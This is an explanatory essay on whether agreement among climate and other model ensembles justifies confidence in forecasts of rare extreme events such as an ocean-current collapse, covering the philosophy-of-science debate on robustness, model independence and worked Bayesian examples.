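# Can agreement among models justify confidence in forecasts of rare extreme events?

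## Background: ensembles, projections and rare extreme events

Forecasters who study a complicated system such as the climate often run several differently built models, called a multi-model ensemble, on the same question and compare the results. Suppose thirty models simulate the coming century and none shows a certain catastrophe, such as the collapse of a large ocean current. One reader might conclude that the catastrophe is practically impossible. Another might put its probability below 1 in 30. A sceptic might answer that the thirty models are hardly evidence at all, because the people who built them share the same training and the same blind spots. These readers could disagree in a similar way about how likely the collapse is if all thirty models showed it.

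"Practically impossible" is too strong even under favourable assumptions. If the true probability is 1% and each model is an independent draw from the possible futures, there is about a 74% chance that all thirty models will miss the event (0.99 to the thirtieth power). The same problem arises in weather forecasting, where the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its model dozens of times for each forecast. According to *Consideration of Probability*, a page of ECMWF's user guide, an event that no run shows may still deserve a probability of 1–2%, and one that every run shows may deserve 98–99%. The ensemble had 51 runs when Richardson described it in *Probabilistic products for NWP* in May 2022, so the correction is roughly one run's share, or about 2%. It accounts for the small number of runs, but not for the sceptic's worry that the models themselves may be wrong.

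### Models and projections

A model here is a set of equations that a computer solves step by step to simulate a system. A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid and applies the known equations of motion and heat to each cell. Many important features, above all clouds, are smaller than a cell, so modellers approximate them with simplified formulas. These formulas contain constants, called parameters, and Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) point out in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* that observations do not always determine their values. Two competent groups can therefore build different models that both match the measurements reasonably well.

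A projection is a model's estimate of what will happen if stated assumptions hold. For the climate, the main assumption is a scenario, meaning a path of future emissions and land use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses this dependence on assumptions to distinguish projections from predictions in the glossary to its sixth assessment, *AR6 WGI Annex VII*. If governments cut emissions faster than a scenario assumes, a projection of four degrees of warming under that scenario has not failed, because its assumption did not hold.

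A forecast drops the "if". To get from projections to a forecast, somebody has to put probabilities on the scenarios:

P(event) = Σ P(event | scenario) × P(scenario)

In an invented example, the ocean current has a 2% chance of collapsing under low emissions and a 10% chance under high emissions, and the two scenarios are equally likely. The forecast chance of collapse is then 6%. Climate models can at best supply the 2% and the 10%. Treating the scenarios as equally likely is a judgement about politics and economies, and agreement among climate models is no evidence for or against it.

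Forecasts can also be checked sooner than projections. A weather forecaster learns within days whether it rained. Climate projections run for decades or centuries, so modellers test their models on past and present climate instead, assuming that a model that does badly on the past will do badly on the future. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla et al., 2026) describes this assumption as both common and a limitation.

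### Kinds of ensemble

The word "ensemble" covers three different exercises, and thirty results without a catastrophe mean something different in each.

An initial-condition ensemble is one model run many times from slightly different starting states. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow into different weather, and nobody can measure the starting state exactly. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) concludes from this that a single run may miss the weather that occurs, even if the model is a perfect copy of the world. If an event appears in none of thirty runs, this indicates that it is unlikely in this model from roughly this starting state.

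A perturbed-parameter ensemble keeps the equations of one model and varies the constants. Some of these ensembles are very large. Knutti and colleagues mention climateprediction.net, a project with tens of thousands of members, and the guidance paper from an IPCC (2010) expert meeting reproduces a study of European winters that used 280 versions of a single model. If the model's equations leave out a process, every version has the same structural error, and changing the constants cannot correct it.

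A multi-model ensemble varies the equations themselves, along with the grid, the numerical methods and the list of processes the builders chose to include. The best-known example is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same set of experiments. Its third phase, which Knutti and colleagues analysed, had 23 models from 16 institutions in 11 countries. Katzenberger and colleagues now count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes. The robustness argument is that agreement among differing models supports greater confidence in what they agree on. It applies most naturally to multi-model ensembles, since only they test the modellers' basic choices at all. Even so, comparing the models would not reveal a process that all the builders left out.

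In practice these kinds of ensemble are mixed, and a count of runs can mislead. *Towards the Probabilistic Earth-System Model* (2008) describes an experiment that re-forecast the years 1991 to 2001 in seven-month runs starting each May and November. Its multi-model ensemble had 45 members, nine from each of five forecasting systems, two of which belonged to the UK Met Office. "All 45 runs agree" would sound much stronger than "all five systems agree", but it would describe the same result. The IPCC guidance advises analysts not to let the number of runs from a model determine its weight.

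### Ensembles of opportunity

Any centre with the interest and the computers can take part in CMIP, so its models are not a sample drawn from all the climate models that could have been built. Some newer groups run adapted versions of existing models. Climate scientists call the result an "ensemble of opportunity". Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*, write that CMIP began as a way to compare models and find their shared biases, and that researchers only later used it to measure uncertainty.

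The spread of a multi-model ensemble depends partly on which models are included. Knutti and colleagues give an example from the third phase of CMIP, where projected warming by 2100 seemed more uncertain under two lower-emission scenarios than under the high-emission one, even though uncertainty should grow roughly in line with warming. This happened because fewer groups had run the high-emission scenario. When the researchers kept only the models that had run all three scenarios, the uncertainty for the lower two shrank sharply.

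A worse problem for rare events is that most groups submit only their best model, so the ensemble is a collection of best guesses. If thirty doctors each name only the most probable diagnosis for the same patient, and each privately gives a rare disease a 5% chance, none of them will name it. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the chance is lower than 5%. Knutti and colleagues similarly criticise climate ensembles for often failing to sample extreme behaviour. If no model simulates an outcome, its probability has to be estimated from something other than the ensemble.

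Tuning may have a similar effect. IPCC's *The Multi-Model Ensemble Approach* (2007) counts it as a strength that builders test each model carefully until its control run, a simulation in which external influences stay constant, is plausible and stable. This is a strength for most purposes, but a group that adjusts its model until nothing drifts could also unintentionally remove a tendency to tip into another state.

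These ensembles are still worth using because, to the extent that the models' errors are independent, they partly cancel in an average. The IPCC could cite seasonal forecasts and simulations of present-day climate in which the average was more accurate than the individual models. But those successes mostly concern typical values. Catastrophes lie in the tail of a probability distribution, which contains the rare, extreme values, and an accurate ensemble average is weak evidence that the ensemble represents the tail accurately.

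### Kinds of rare outcome

"Rare and extreme" covers outcomes that have little in common from a modeller's point of view.

Some rare extreme events are far-tail values of a familiar quantity, such as the temperature in a record heatwave. The IPCC similarly defines a climate extreme as a value beyond some threshold near the end of the observed range. Analysts often express the rarity of such a value as a return period, the average time between events of at least that size. A 1-in-100-year heatwave, for example, has a 1% probability in any given year. Lesser heatwaves are common enough for statisticians to study and extrapolate from. If thirty models produce no heatwave of a given size, more runs of the same models may well produce one.

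Other rare extreme events are changes of regime, in which the system crosses a limit and starts to behave in a qualitatively different way. The standard example is the collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm upper-ocean water north and cold deep water south. Measurements of the circulation in its present state are a poor guide to where the limit lies and whether the system will reach it. Thirty best-guess models might all put the limit slightly too far away, and extra runs of those models would repeat the mistake.

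An event with no precedent is even harder to forecast, because it may be unclear whether the mechanism behind it exists. One example is marine ice cliff instability, which the IPCC's glossary lists as hypothetical. In this proposed mechanism, an ice sheet that has lost the floating shelf in front of it can expose a cliff so tall (about 100 metres above the water) that the ice cannot bear the stress, and the cliff collapses repeatedly. A model whose equations omit the mechanism will give the event a probability of zero whatever its parameters, because of a decision its builders made.

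Which category an event belongs to can depend on the length of the record. Sea level rose very fast between about 14,700 and 14,300 years ago, for instance, so a rapid rise with no precedent in tide-gauge records has one in the geological record. The category still makes a large practical difference, because more computing time can make up for a shortage of runs but not for a mechanism missing from the models.

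### What "the ensemble gives 5%" can mean

If a report based on an ensemble of twenty models gives a 5% probability for the catastrophe, that statement could mean at least three things.

A 5% probability may mean that one model in twenty shows the event. Weather services turn counts into probabilities this way. For example, if 34% of ECMWF's runs give at least 2 mm of rain in twelve hours, the forecast probability is 34%. Whether this is sound for twenty different models depends on how the models relate to the real world, and the IPCC guidance distinguishes two assumptions that researchers make, often without stating them. The first is that reality is like another member of the ensemble, drawn from the same pool as the models. The share of models that show the event is then a reasonable estimate of its probability. The second is that the models scatter around the truth as repeated measurements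 scatter around a true length. Adding models then narrows the uncertainty towards zero, and the share reflects the size of the models' errors more than any chance of the event in the world.

In a 2001 study that the IPCC summarises, Räisänen and Palmer tested using the share of models that show an event as the event's probability. They treated one model as if it were the real world and predicted its behaviour from the others. Users who acted on these probabilities would have had lower costs than users who relied on a single model. The result is encouraging, but the design assumes that reality resembles a member of the ensemble. *Towards a typology* reports that most studies of the question find it problematic to treat model shares as real-world probabilities, because it is unclear how much of the climate's possible behaviour these ensembles cover.

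The 5% may instead be an average of probabilities. If each group runs its model many times, each model gives its own probability for the event, and an analyst can take the mean. (With only one run per model, the share of models that produce the event is a rough estimate of this mean.) But the mean can hide disagreement between models. Twenty models average 5% if each gives 5%, and also if nineteen give zero and one gives certainty. In the first case the models agree that the event is a matter of luck, while in the second they disagree about whether it is impossible or inevitable, and it would be useful to find out why one model differs.

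The 5% may instead be a claim about track record, meaning that events to which this method gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. Only this meaning implies that the number is a calibrated probability. The other two are calculated from model output and may or may not be calibrated. Even for weather, the gap between the share of runs showing an event and how often it happens can be wide. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* includes an example for temperatures four days ahead. When 20% of the runs showed a temperature more than 8°C above normal for the season, temperatures that high occurred 35% of the time. In another example, for rain six days ahead, when 90% of the runs showed more than 1 mm in a day, that much rain fell only 60% of the time.

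Weather forecasters can correct errors like these because they can compare a new forecast with its outcome every day. A calibration test needs many pairs of forecasts and outcomes, and none exist for the collapse of an ocean current. Researchers can at most test the method on more common events and argue that the result also applies to the collapse.

Models of AI progress are in an even weaker position. They too form ensembles of opportunity, consisting of whatever models interested researchers happened to build. Most, including takeoff models, which describe how fast AI capability grows once AI does much of AI research, are small systems of equations. These equations link quantities such as computing power, research effort and the pace of progress, and the modellers set several of the inputs by judgement. Weather and climate modellers can test their equations against a long observational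 record, but the record for AI is short and contains no completed example of the transition that takeoff models describe.

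## What agreement among models can confirm

Climate scientists often treat agreement among models as a reason for confidence. Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, reports that Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton counted 118 articles whose authors did so in six leading climate journals since 1990. Philosophers of science have mostly doubted that agreement justifies this confidence. Their dispute goes back to an argument from ecology.

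### Levins and the "independent lies"

Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured parameters, more than anyone could solve or measure. Ecologists therefore had to simplify, and they could not always tell whether a result came from the biology or from the simplification. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share one biological assumption. If they all lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, Levins did not offer the method as a guarantee of truth.

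Spelled out, the robustness argument runs as follows:

1. Several models share a core assumption C and differ in their simplifications.
2. Every one of them gives the result R.
3. The simplifications differ enough that R probably does not depend on any of them.
4. So R follows from C.
5. C is true of the real system.
6. So R is probably true of the real system.

Agreement is only the second premise. The third depends on how people built the models, and the fifth needs evidence from outside them.

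Levins's main example was the question of why some species tolerate a wide range of conditions while others specialise. He argued that uncertain environments favour broad tolerance, and he supported this with three models. The first had two kinds of habitat and gave every type of organism a tolerance curve of the same shape. The second had a continuous range of environments and fixed only the area under the curve, so a species could do better in one environment only by doing worse in another. Both left out genetics, so he added a third model with one gene in two variants, where the rules of inheritance limit which populations can exist. All three led to the same conclusion. The third was especially useful because it dropped a simplification the first two shared.

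He also described a case where two models agree and the result is still fragile. The claim was that species with a high growth rate have smaller populations on average. Ecologists can derive it from the standard equation for limited growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the population, r the growth rate and K the number that the environment can support. The ecologist Leigh showed that the claim also holds in a very different system, with many predators and prey and no K. Levins traced both results to one feature: in each model, a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Nobody had intended r to mean that, and it may be false of real species. A small change can even reverse the result. If outside predators remove a fraction p of the population per unit of time, the equation gains a term −px and the population settles at K(1 − p/r). With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, that is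 500 animals when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5, so the faster-growing species now has the larger population.

### The objection that agreement is not data

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that this method is supposed to confirm results without any data. Running a second model adds no observation of the ecosystem. Suppose that a result R, if true, makes certain measurements likely. Those measurements are just as likely under R whether one model implies R or ten do, so the models' agreement doesn't make the measurements stronger evidence for R.

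The inference works if we know that at least one of the models is true, because the true model implies every result they share. Modellers hardly ever know this. Levins himself held that all models are partly false, and it is not obvious why ten false models should be better evidence than one.

Levins had claimed that an inference is more reliable when several models jointly yield it. In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), he wrote that this had once seemed too obvious to need an argument. Lloyd thinks the two sides were addressing different questions. Orzack and Sober asked whether agreement directly supports the predicted result, while Levins was thinking of data that support the models' shared core and the varied assumptions around it. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, defended the method by spelling out the conditional claim that a robust theorem makes: other things being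 equal, if a system has the core, the result will follow.

On this reading, agreement supports the step from core to result (line 4 above), but support for the core itself has to come from observations. If thirty models all show an ocean current collapsing because of the same feedback, their agreement is a reason to think that a feedback of that strength would cause a collapse. Oceanographers would still have to take measurements to find out whether the real feedback is that strong.

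### Parker's three inferences

Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, asked what scientists can infer from agreement among climate models when the results of interest are decades away and nobody can check them yet. She says a simulation indicates that a hypothesis is true if the hypothesis would have to be true were the simulation's output an accurate description of the real climate. If every simulation gives a temperature rise between 1.2 and 1.4°C, for example, the ensemble agrees that the rise will be between 1 and 1.5°C. She considered only hypotheses that scientists want to investigate and do not already think very likely or very unlikely. The collapse of an ocean current qualifies as long as experts still disagree about how likely it is.

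The strongest conclusion to draw from agreement is that the hypothesis is likely to be true. This follows if at least one model in the ensemble is likely to be right about it, because when all the models agree, the right one agrees too. Building the ensemble to cover the whole range of plausible models would support that premise, but ensembles of opportunity are not built this way. A track record in which such ensembles usually contained a model that was right would also support it. For changes over many decades there is almost no such record, and a good fit to past data is weaker evidence when modellers tuned their models to achieve it.

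A more cautious conclusion is that confidence in the hypothesis should go up, wherever it started. By Bayes' theorem, agreement raises the probability of a hypothesis H exactly when

P(agreement | H) > P(agreement | not H)

and it raises it a lot only if the first number is much larger. Parker thought that scientists could not show this for climate models. All of them leave out some processes and idealise others in similar ways, so they might well agree on H even if it were false.

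She also considered two other arguments for the same conclusion. The first uses Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that jurors vote independently and that each is right more often than not. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 jurors is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But climate models make correlated errors, so they don't meet the independence condition. Some versions of the theorem allow for correlation, but using them requires some idea of how large it is. The second argument treats the ensemble as a sample from a larger population of models, as a pollster treats a thousand voters. But the models were not drawn at random, and it is unclear what the population would be.

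The last conclusion Parker considered is about security, an idea from the philosopher Kent Staley. A claim to have evidence is more secure if it would survive some of its background assumptions turning out to be false. For example, a doctor who diagnoses an infection from both a blood test and a scan has more secure evidence, since a contaminated blood sample would not affect the scan. Agreement among models could add security in the same way if each model's result would count as evidence given that model's own assumptions, and if one set of assumptions could fail while another held. Parker questioned the first condition because the value of a single model's result as evidence for a hypothesis about long-term climate is largely unknown. She did not claim that such a result counts against the hypothesis.

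She called these findings "disappointing". They don't undermine the general expectation of further warming, because it is also based on basic physics, observations and much simpler models.

### Tested cores and eliminated rivals

Lloyd makes that wider body of evidence part of the robustness argument. In her account, we can have confidence in a family of models that share a "causal core", and that core supports the family's predictions. Today's climate models share a core of equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy, but they differ in how they treat clouds, ocean mixing and much else.

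Her main example compares two families of models in simulations of the twentieth century. The average of 58 simulations from fourteen models that included greenhouse gases matched the observed warming of about 0.8°C. Five models that included only natural influences, such as volcanoes, also agreed with one another across 19 simulations, but their temperatures were too low. Because the models in each family agreed, agreement cannot distinguish the two families. They are distinguished by the observations, by laboratory evidence on greenhouse gases that goes back to John Tyndall in the nineteenth century, and by separate measurements that support the various treatments of clouds and oceans.

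Lloyd's argument is stronger than an appeal to agreement alone, but it transfers poorly to rare events. She designed it for causal explanations of past climate, and she warns that a good explanation can be a poor predictor. For example, exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles, yet only some of the people exposed fall ill. Similarly, a family of models can be well tested on why the planet warms but nearly untested on when an ocean current collapses. Its success in explaining warming would then be little evidence that it can predict a collapse, unless the same part of the model produces both.

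Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) proposes a different test, based on which explanations each additional model can rule out. Suppose an ocean current collapses in ten models with coarse grids. Real ocean physics could explain the collapse, but so could distortion from the coarse grids. An eleventh coarse model doesn't help, because both explanations predict a collapse there too. A fine-grid model does help, because the two explanations predict different results for it. If the current still collapses, the coarse grids probably didn't cause the collapse in the other models.

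Schupbach's account explains why Levins's third model mattered so much, and it gives modellers something practical to do. But researchers can eliminate only the rival explanations that they have thought of and can build a model to test. If every available model omits some process, that omission could still explain why they agree, however many of them are run.

### Dethier's reply to Parker

Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, accepts that agreement among models rarely settles questions at the frontier of climate science. He attributes this to the questions themselves and disputes the usual explanation, that the models are too similar.

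To show this he uses a formula from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. Let E be the set of all the models' outputs, e₁ to eₙ, and let h₁ and h₂ be two hypotheses. Then

P(E | h₁) / P(E | h₂) = [S(E, h₁) / S(E, h₂)] × ∏ [P(eᵢ | h₁) / P(eᵢ | h₂)]

The left side is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of h₁ against h₂ by this number gives the new odds. The product on the right combines the evidence from each model as if the models were independent. The S terms correct for the fact that they are not:

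S(E, h) = P(E | h) / ∏ P(eᵢ | h)

S is large when the outputs are much more likely to occur together, given h, than independent outputs would be.

The correction is easiest to see when one model is an exact copy of another. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving a certain output if h₁ is true and a 40% chance if h₂ is true, so that output has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If two independent models both gave it, the combined ratio would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the second model is a copy of the first, S is 0.6/0.36 under h₁ and 0.4/0.16 under h₂. The correction is the first value divided by the second, or about 0.67. Multiplying 2.25 by the correction gives 1.5 again, so the copy neither adds to the first model's evidence nor weakens it.

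Dethier derives two conditions that together guarantee that the outputs favour h₁:

- **Convergence:** each output, taken alone, is more probable under h₁ than under h₂.
- **Weak variation:** S(E, h₂)/S(E, h₁) is smaller than the product of the individual likelihood ratios. Roughly, h₂ may explain the clustering of the outputs better than h₁ does, but not by so much that this cancels the evidence from the individual models.

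Dethier then considers the yes-or-no question of whether equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Here h₂ is the negation of h₁, and he argues that both conditions are very easy to meet. Convergence would fail, he says, only if some model were worse than a coin flip, so that an estimate inside the range was a reason to doubt that the true value is there. Omitted processes and crude idealisations are reasons to widen or shift a model's margin of error, but they don't usually make an estimate inside the range evidence that the true value is outside it. But if scientists knew that a missing feedback would add 3°C, an estimate of 2°C would be evidence for a value near 5°C, outside the range.

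Parker had noticed a possible gap in this reasoning. Even if each model is better than chance, the group may be more likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is false than when it is true. That would be a failure of weak variation. Dethier replies that tests would then show the models tending to agree when they are wrong, whereas Knutti and colleagues found that climate models tend to be wrong in different ways.

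He adds a toy example to show that the support can be substantial. Ten models each give a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 in favor of a hypothesis, but its negation explains their clustering five times as well as the hypothesis does. The combined ratio is 0.2 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 12, so someone who began 50% confident in the hypothesis should end up more than 90% confident.

Dethier calls these assumptions pessimistic if anything, but that depends on how similar the models are. Ten exact copies would require a penalty of 1.5⁹, or about 38, leaving a ratio of 1.5. A penalty of five treats the ten models as about six independent ones, which is generous if most of them share code and ancestry. The effect of agreement also depends on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand, since a ratio of 12 raises a probability of 50% to over 90% but raises a probability of 1% only to about 10%.

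Rare events raise a further problem for convergence. Dethier describes convergence as failing when a model is worse than chance, but it also fails when the model's output is equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false. That would be odd for climate sensitivity but may be routine for a catastrophe. If a model leaves out the mechanism of a collapse, it will show no collapse whether or not one is coming, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Thirty such models give a ratio of 1³⁰, which is still 1, so their unanimous result is no evidence either way, even though none of them is worse than chance. The reassuring link between error and disagreement is also weaker for rare events, because researchers can establish it only for quantities they have been able to check.

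### Agreement on overlapping ranges

Scientists usually ask which of several overlapping ranges climate sensitivity lies in. If every model gives a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C, then every model also gives a value between 1.0 and 5.0°C, and between −100 and 100°C. The models agree on all three ranges, so their agreement cannot be a reason to favour one over another.

Everyone would still prefer the narrower range to the absurd one, and Dethier thinks they are right to, because the distribution of the estimates matters and agreement ignores it. One ensemble might have all its values between 2.9 and 3.1°C, and another might have them scattered from 1.6 to 4.4°C. Both agree on 1.5–4.5°C, but they are plainly different evidence, and statistical methods can use that difference.

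Agreement is stronger evidence when scientists know how large the errors of their instruments could be. In the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin compared many ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. He knew roughly how far off each method could be, so he could check whether a single range of values was compatible with all of them. Climate modellers have no comparable error bounds for their models.

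In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, extremely unlikely to be below 1°C and very unlikely to be above 6°C. The models' own values ran from 2.1 to 4.7°C, so not all of them fell within even the "likely" range. The IPCC had combined them with other evidence. Dethier takes this as a sign that agreement was the wrong way to use the models and that better ways may be available. That is a reasonable hope for climate sensitivity, where the models' values carry information, but a better statistical method would not help with models that lack the relevant mechanism.

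### Three claims about a collapse

People who discuss a rare catastrophe often confuse the claims that it is possible, that it will happen by some date, and that it has a certain probability. Agreement among models provides very different evidence about each claim.

The claim that a collapse is possible has a clear negation, so agreement among models can help confirm it. A single simulated collapse shows that one set of equations permits it. If models with different grids and ocean schemes all simulate one, the result is much harder to dismiss as a quirk of one model's numerics, as Schupbach's account would predict. Thirty simulations without a collapse do not support impossibility in the same way. Each one entails, at most, that no collapse occurs under the conditions simulated, so by Parker's definition these models do not even agree that a collapse is impossible.

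Whether a collapse will happen this century under a stated emissions scenario is also a yes-or-no question. Agreement among models can change the probability of a collapse, provided that their outputs depend on whatever determines whether one happens in the real ocean. Suppose someone starts at 10% and then learns that all thirty models show no collapse. She thinks this result had a 95% chance if no collapse is coming and, because the models share faults, a 60% chance even if one is. Her probability should fall from 10% to about 7%. If she had put the second figure at 5%, it would have fallen below 1%. The size of the change depends mostly on how likely the models are to miss a real collapse together, which can't be learned from their agreement.

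Even here, the overlap problem can arise with dates. If every model shows a collapse before 2100, every model also shows one before 2150 and before 2200, so their agreement doesn't favour the 2100 deadline over the later ones. The spread of collapse dates across the models is more informative for deciding how soon to build defences.

Agreement among models helps least in showing that the probability of a collapse is 2% rather than 10%, although an insurer would charge roughly five times as much to cover the second. A single simulation either contains a collapse or does not, and neither result determines the probability. The number of collapses across many simulations can still be evidence. If thirty models were independent draws from the possible futures, seeing no collapse would be about 13 times as likely at 2% (0.98³⁰, or 55%) as at 10% (0.9³⁰, or 4%). That ratio depends on the models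 being independent, and it would be about 1.3 if the thirty carried only as much information as three independent models.

Modellers can instead run each model many times, so that each gives a probability. A probability of exactly 2% excludes one of exactly 10%, but different models will almost never give exactly the same value. They can, however, agree on a range. If their probabilities all fall between 1% and 3%, they agree that the chance of collapse is below 5%, but also that it is below 10% and below 50%. Choosing among those bounds requires judging how far all the models could be wrong in the same direction.

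## Independence: how many models an ensemble really contains

A unanimous ensemble provides less evidence the more likely its models are to be wrong together. Thirty models count as thirty pieces of evidence if their errors are unrelated, but as only one if they are copies of the same model. Real ensembles fall in between, but exactly where is hard to work out, partly because people mean different things when they call models independent.

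### What "independent" can mean

The robustness argument needs models with independent errors, meaning that learning that one model is two degrees too warm gives no clue about whether another is too warm as well. People sometimes use "independence" to mean something else. They may mean independent construction, where the groups that built the models did not share code, staff or ideas, or diversity of assumptions, where the models treat something such as clouds quite differently.

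How two models were built and what they assume is only indirect evidence of whether they make the same errors. Two groups that have never met can make the same mistake because they learned from the same textbooks, or because neither has a computer fast enough to simulate individual clouds. Two models that share most of their code can also behave differently if their builders set the parameters differently.

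In *What does it mean when climate models agree?* (2010), Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton complained that climate scientists had hardly examined whether their models were independent. In what they called a rough survey, they counted 118 articles that relied on agreement among models. In the whole literature they found only one limited attempt to develop a method for measuring independence, by Abramowitz and Gupta, who compared land-surface models by how far their outputs diverged. Pirtle and colleagues pointed out that this measure can mislead. It counts two models as dependent if they reach the same output from different physical assumptions, even though a robustness argument needs exactly that kind of agreement. It also counts two models as dependent if they agree because both are accurate.

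### How models come to share errors

The most obvious reason models are not independent is that they share code. Drawing on the historian Paul Edwards, Pirtle and colleagues describe how climate modelling spread from a handful of groups in the 1960s. New groups commonly started from a version of another group's model, and former students and postdocs of the original groups founded some of them. Almost nobody wrote a model from scratch because it was so expensive. The 23 models in the IPCC's 2007 assessment included the same Canadian model at two resolutions and two American models that seemed to differ only in a few numerical settings.

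Modelling groups also use some of the same components. Katzenberger and colleagues give the example of McICA, a scheme for calculating how radiation passes through a cloudy atmosphere. Modellers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway all use it because it is efficient and flexible, but any error in it would affect all their models.

Tuning can produce shared errors even without shared code. Modellers adjust uncertain parameters until their model fits the observations, and there is only one observed climate to fit. Tebaldi and Knutti, whom Pirtle and colleagues quote, noted that scientists who are satisfied with a model rarely look for other parameter values that fit equally well but give a different projection. A good fit can also hide errors that cancel. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a study of recent models in which errors in cloud cover and in the water content of clouds partly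 offset each other, making the overall effect of clouds on radiation look more accurate than it should. If several groups tune their models to match that overall effect, the models may fit today's climate and then go wrong together when the errors stop cancelling.

Models can share omissions too. Almost all of the 23 models in the 2007 assessment included sulphate particles, which reflect sunlight, but very few included urban air pollution as a separate category.

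Finally, researchers may discard the results that stand out. Pirtle and colleagues discuss a 2009 study of Arctic sea ice by Wang and Overland, who kept the six models that best matched past ice cover and then cited the similarity of their projections as a reason for confidence. A study of the South Asian monsoon cut 22 models to six in a similar way, and all six projected more rain. Only one model was in both sets. Dropping models that do badly is often sensible, but the remaining models may agree partly because they were selected by the same test.

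For rare extremes, this filtering can remove the behaviour being studied. In *Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles* (2011), Yokohata, Annan and colleagues analysed several perturbed-parameter ensembles. One began with 40 versions of a Japanese model, but the researchers used only 32 because the other eight kept warming without stabilising after a doubling of carbon dioxide. They also left out one of 129 versions of a British model because it drifted into unrealistic cooling. These choices were reasonable for a study of present-day climate, but anyone who used the remaining 32 versions of the Japanese model to study whether warming could continue without stabilising would find no examples of it.

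### Climate-model family trees

Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and identified 12 main families. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research centre, reports in a summary of their work that the three largest families supplied about 52% of the models in CMIP's fifth phase and about 70% in its sixth.

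Models from the same family often behave alike, but not always. Six models in the sixth phase descended from an atmosphere model built at Britain's Hadley Centre. They had very similar climate feedbacks, and as a group their climate sensitivity was above average. By contrast, the 17 descendants of the American Community Climate Model had sensitivities spread widely around the ensemble average, as did 14 descendants of ECMWF's model. Models that share a component can still behave differently, because each group tunes the component to work with the rest of its own model.

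New models are also often based on earlier ones. The study *Climate model genealogy* found that most models in CMIP's fifth phase were closely tied to their predecessors. When a new generation reproduces an old result, that is therefore weaker confirmation than if the models had been built from scratch.

### The effective number of models

A simple formula shows how much dependence can cost. Suppose that n models each have an error with variance σ², and that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

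σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the models were independent, averaging m of them would give an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of models:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Thirty models whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3 carry about as much information as 30/9.7, or about 3.1, independent models. Increasing the number to 84, roughly the number of models now in CMIP, raises this only to 3.2, and it can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3, however many models are added. If the correlation were 0.1, the original thirty would be equivalent to almost eight independent models. Finding a model with unrelated errors can therefore be more useful than adding dozens that are similar to the existing ones.

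The formula describes the error in an average, so using it to judge whether a catastrophe will happen requires care. A correlation of 0.3 in temperature errors doesn't imply a correlation of 0.3 in the tendency to miss a collapse. An ensemble can be as informative as ten independent models on one question but provide no evidence on another if every model lacks the relevant mechanism.

### When unanimity points to a flaw

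By this formula, an extra model may add very little but never does harm. This no longer holds if all the models might share a hidden flaw, because continued agreement can then become evidence of the flaw.

Suppose a catastrophe has a prior probability of 1%. A sound model predicts it 90% of the time if it is coming and 10% of the time if it isn't, and sound models err independently. Whether or not the catastrophe is coming, there is also a 5% chance that a common flaw makes every model predict it.

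Five models now all answer "yes". They could do so because of the flaw or without it, so the probabilities of this result are

P(5 yes | catastrophe) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.611

P(5 yes | no catastrophe) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.050

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the catastrophe is

(0.01 × 0.611) / (0.01 × 0.611 + 0.99 × 0.050) ≈ 0.11

The five models' answers raise the probability from 1% to about 11%. If the models could not share a flaw, the same answers would raise it to 99.8%.

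With twenty models, unanimous agreement is even weaker evidence. If the catastrophe is coming, twenty sound models will all predict it only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), since each is wrong one time in ten. The probability of unanimous agreement therefore falls to about 0.166 if the catastrophe is coming but stays at 0.050 if it isn't, so when all twenty models predict the catastrophe, its probability is only about 3%.

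| Models, all answering "yes" | Probability of catastrophe if no flaw is possible | Probability of catastrophe with a 5% chance of a flaw | Probability that the flaw is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 6% | 33% |
| 3 | 88% | 13% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 11% | 90% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 7% | 94% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 3% | 98% |

The evidence is strongest with three models. Four "yes" answers and one "no" would be much better evidence than five "yes" answers, raising the probability to 88%, because in this example a single "no" proves that the flaw is absent. Real flaws rarely guarantee a "yes" from every model, so a single "no" should be less reassuring in practice.

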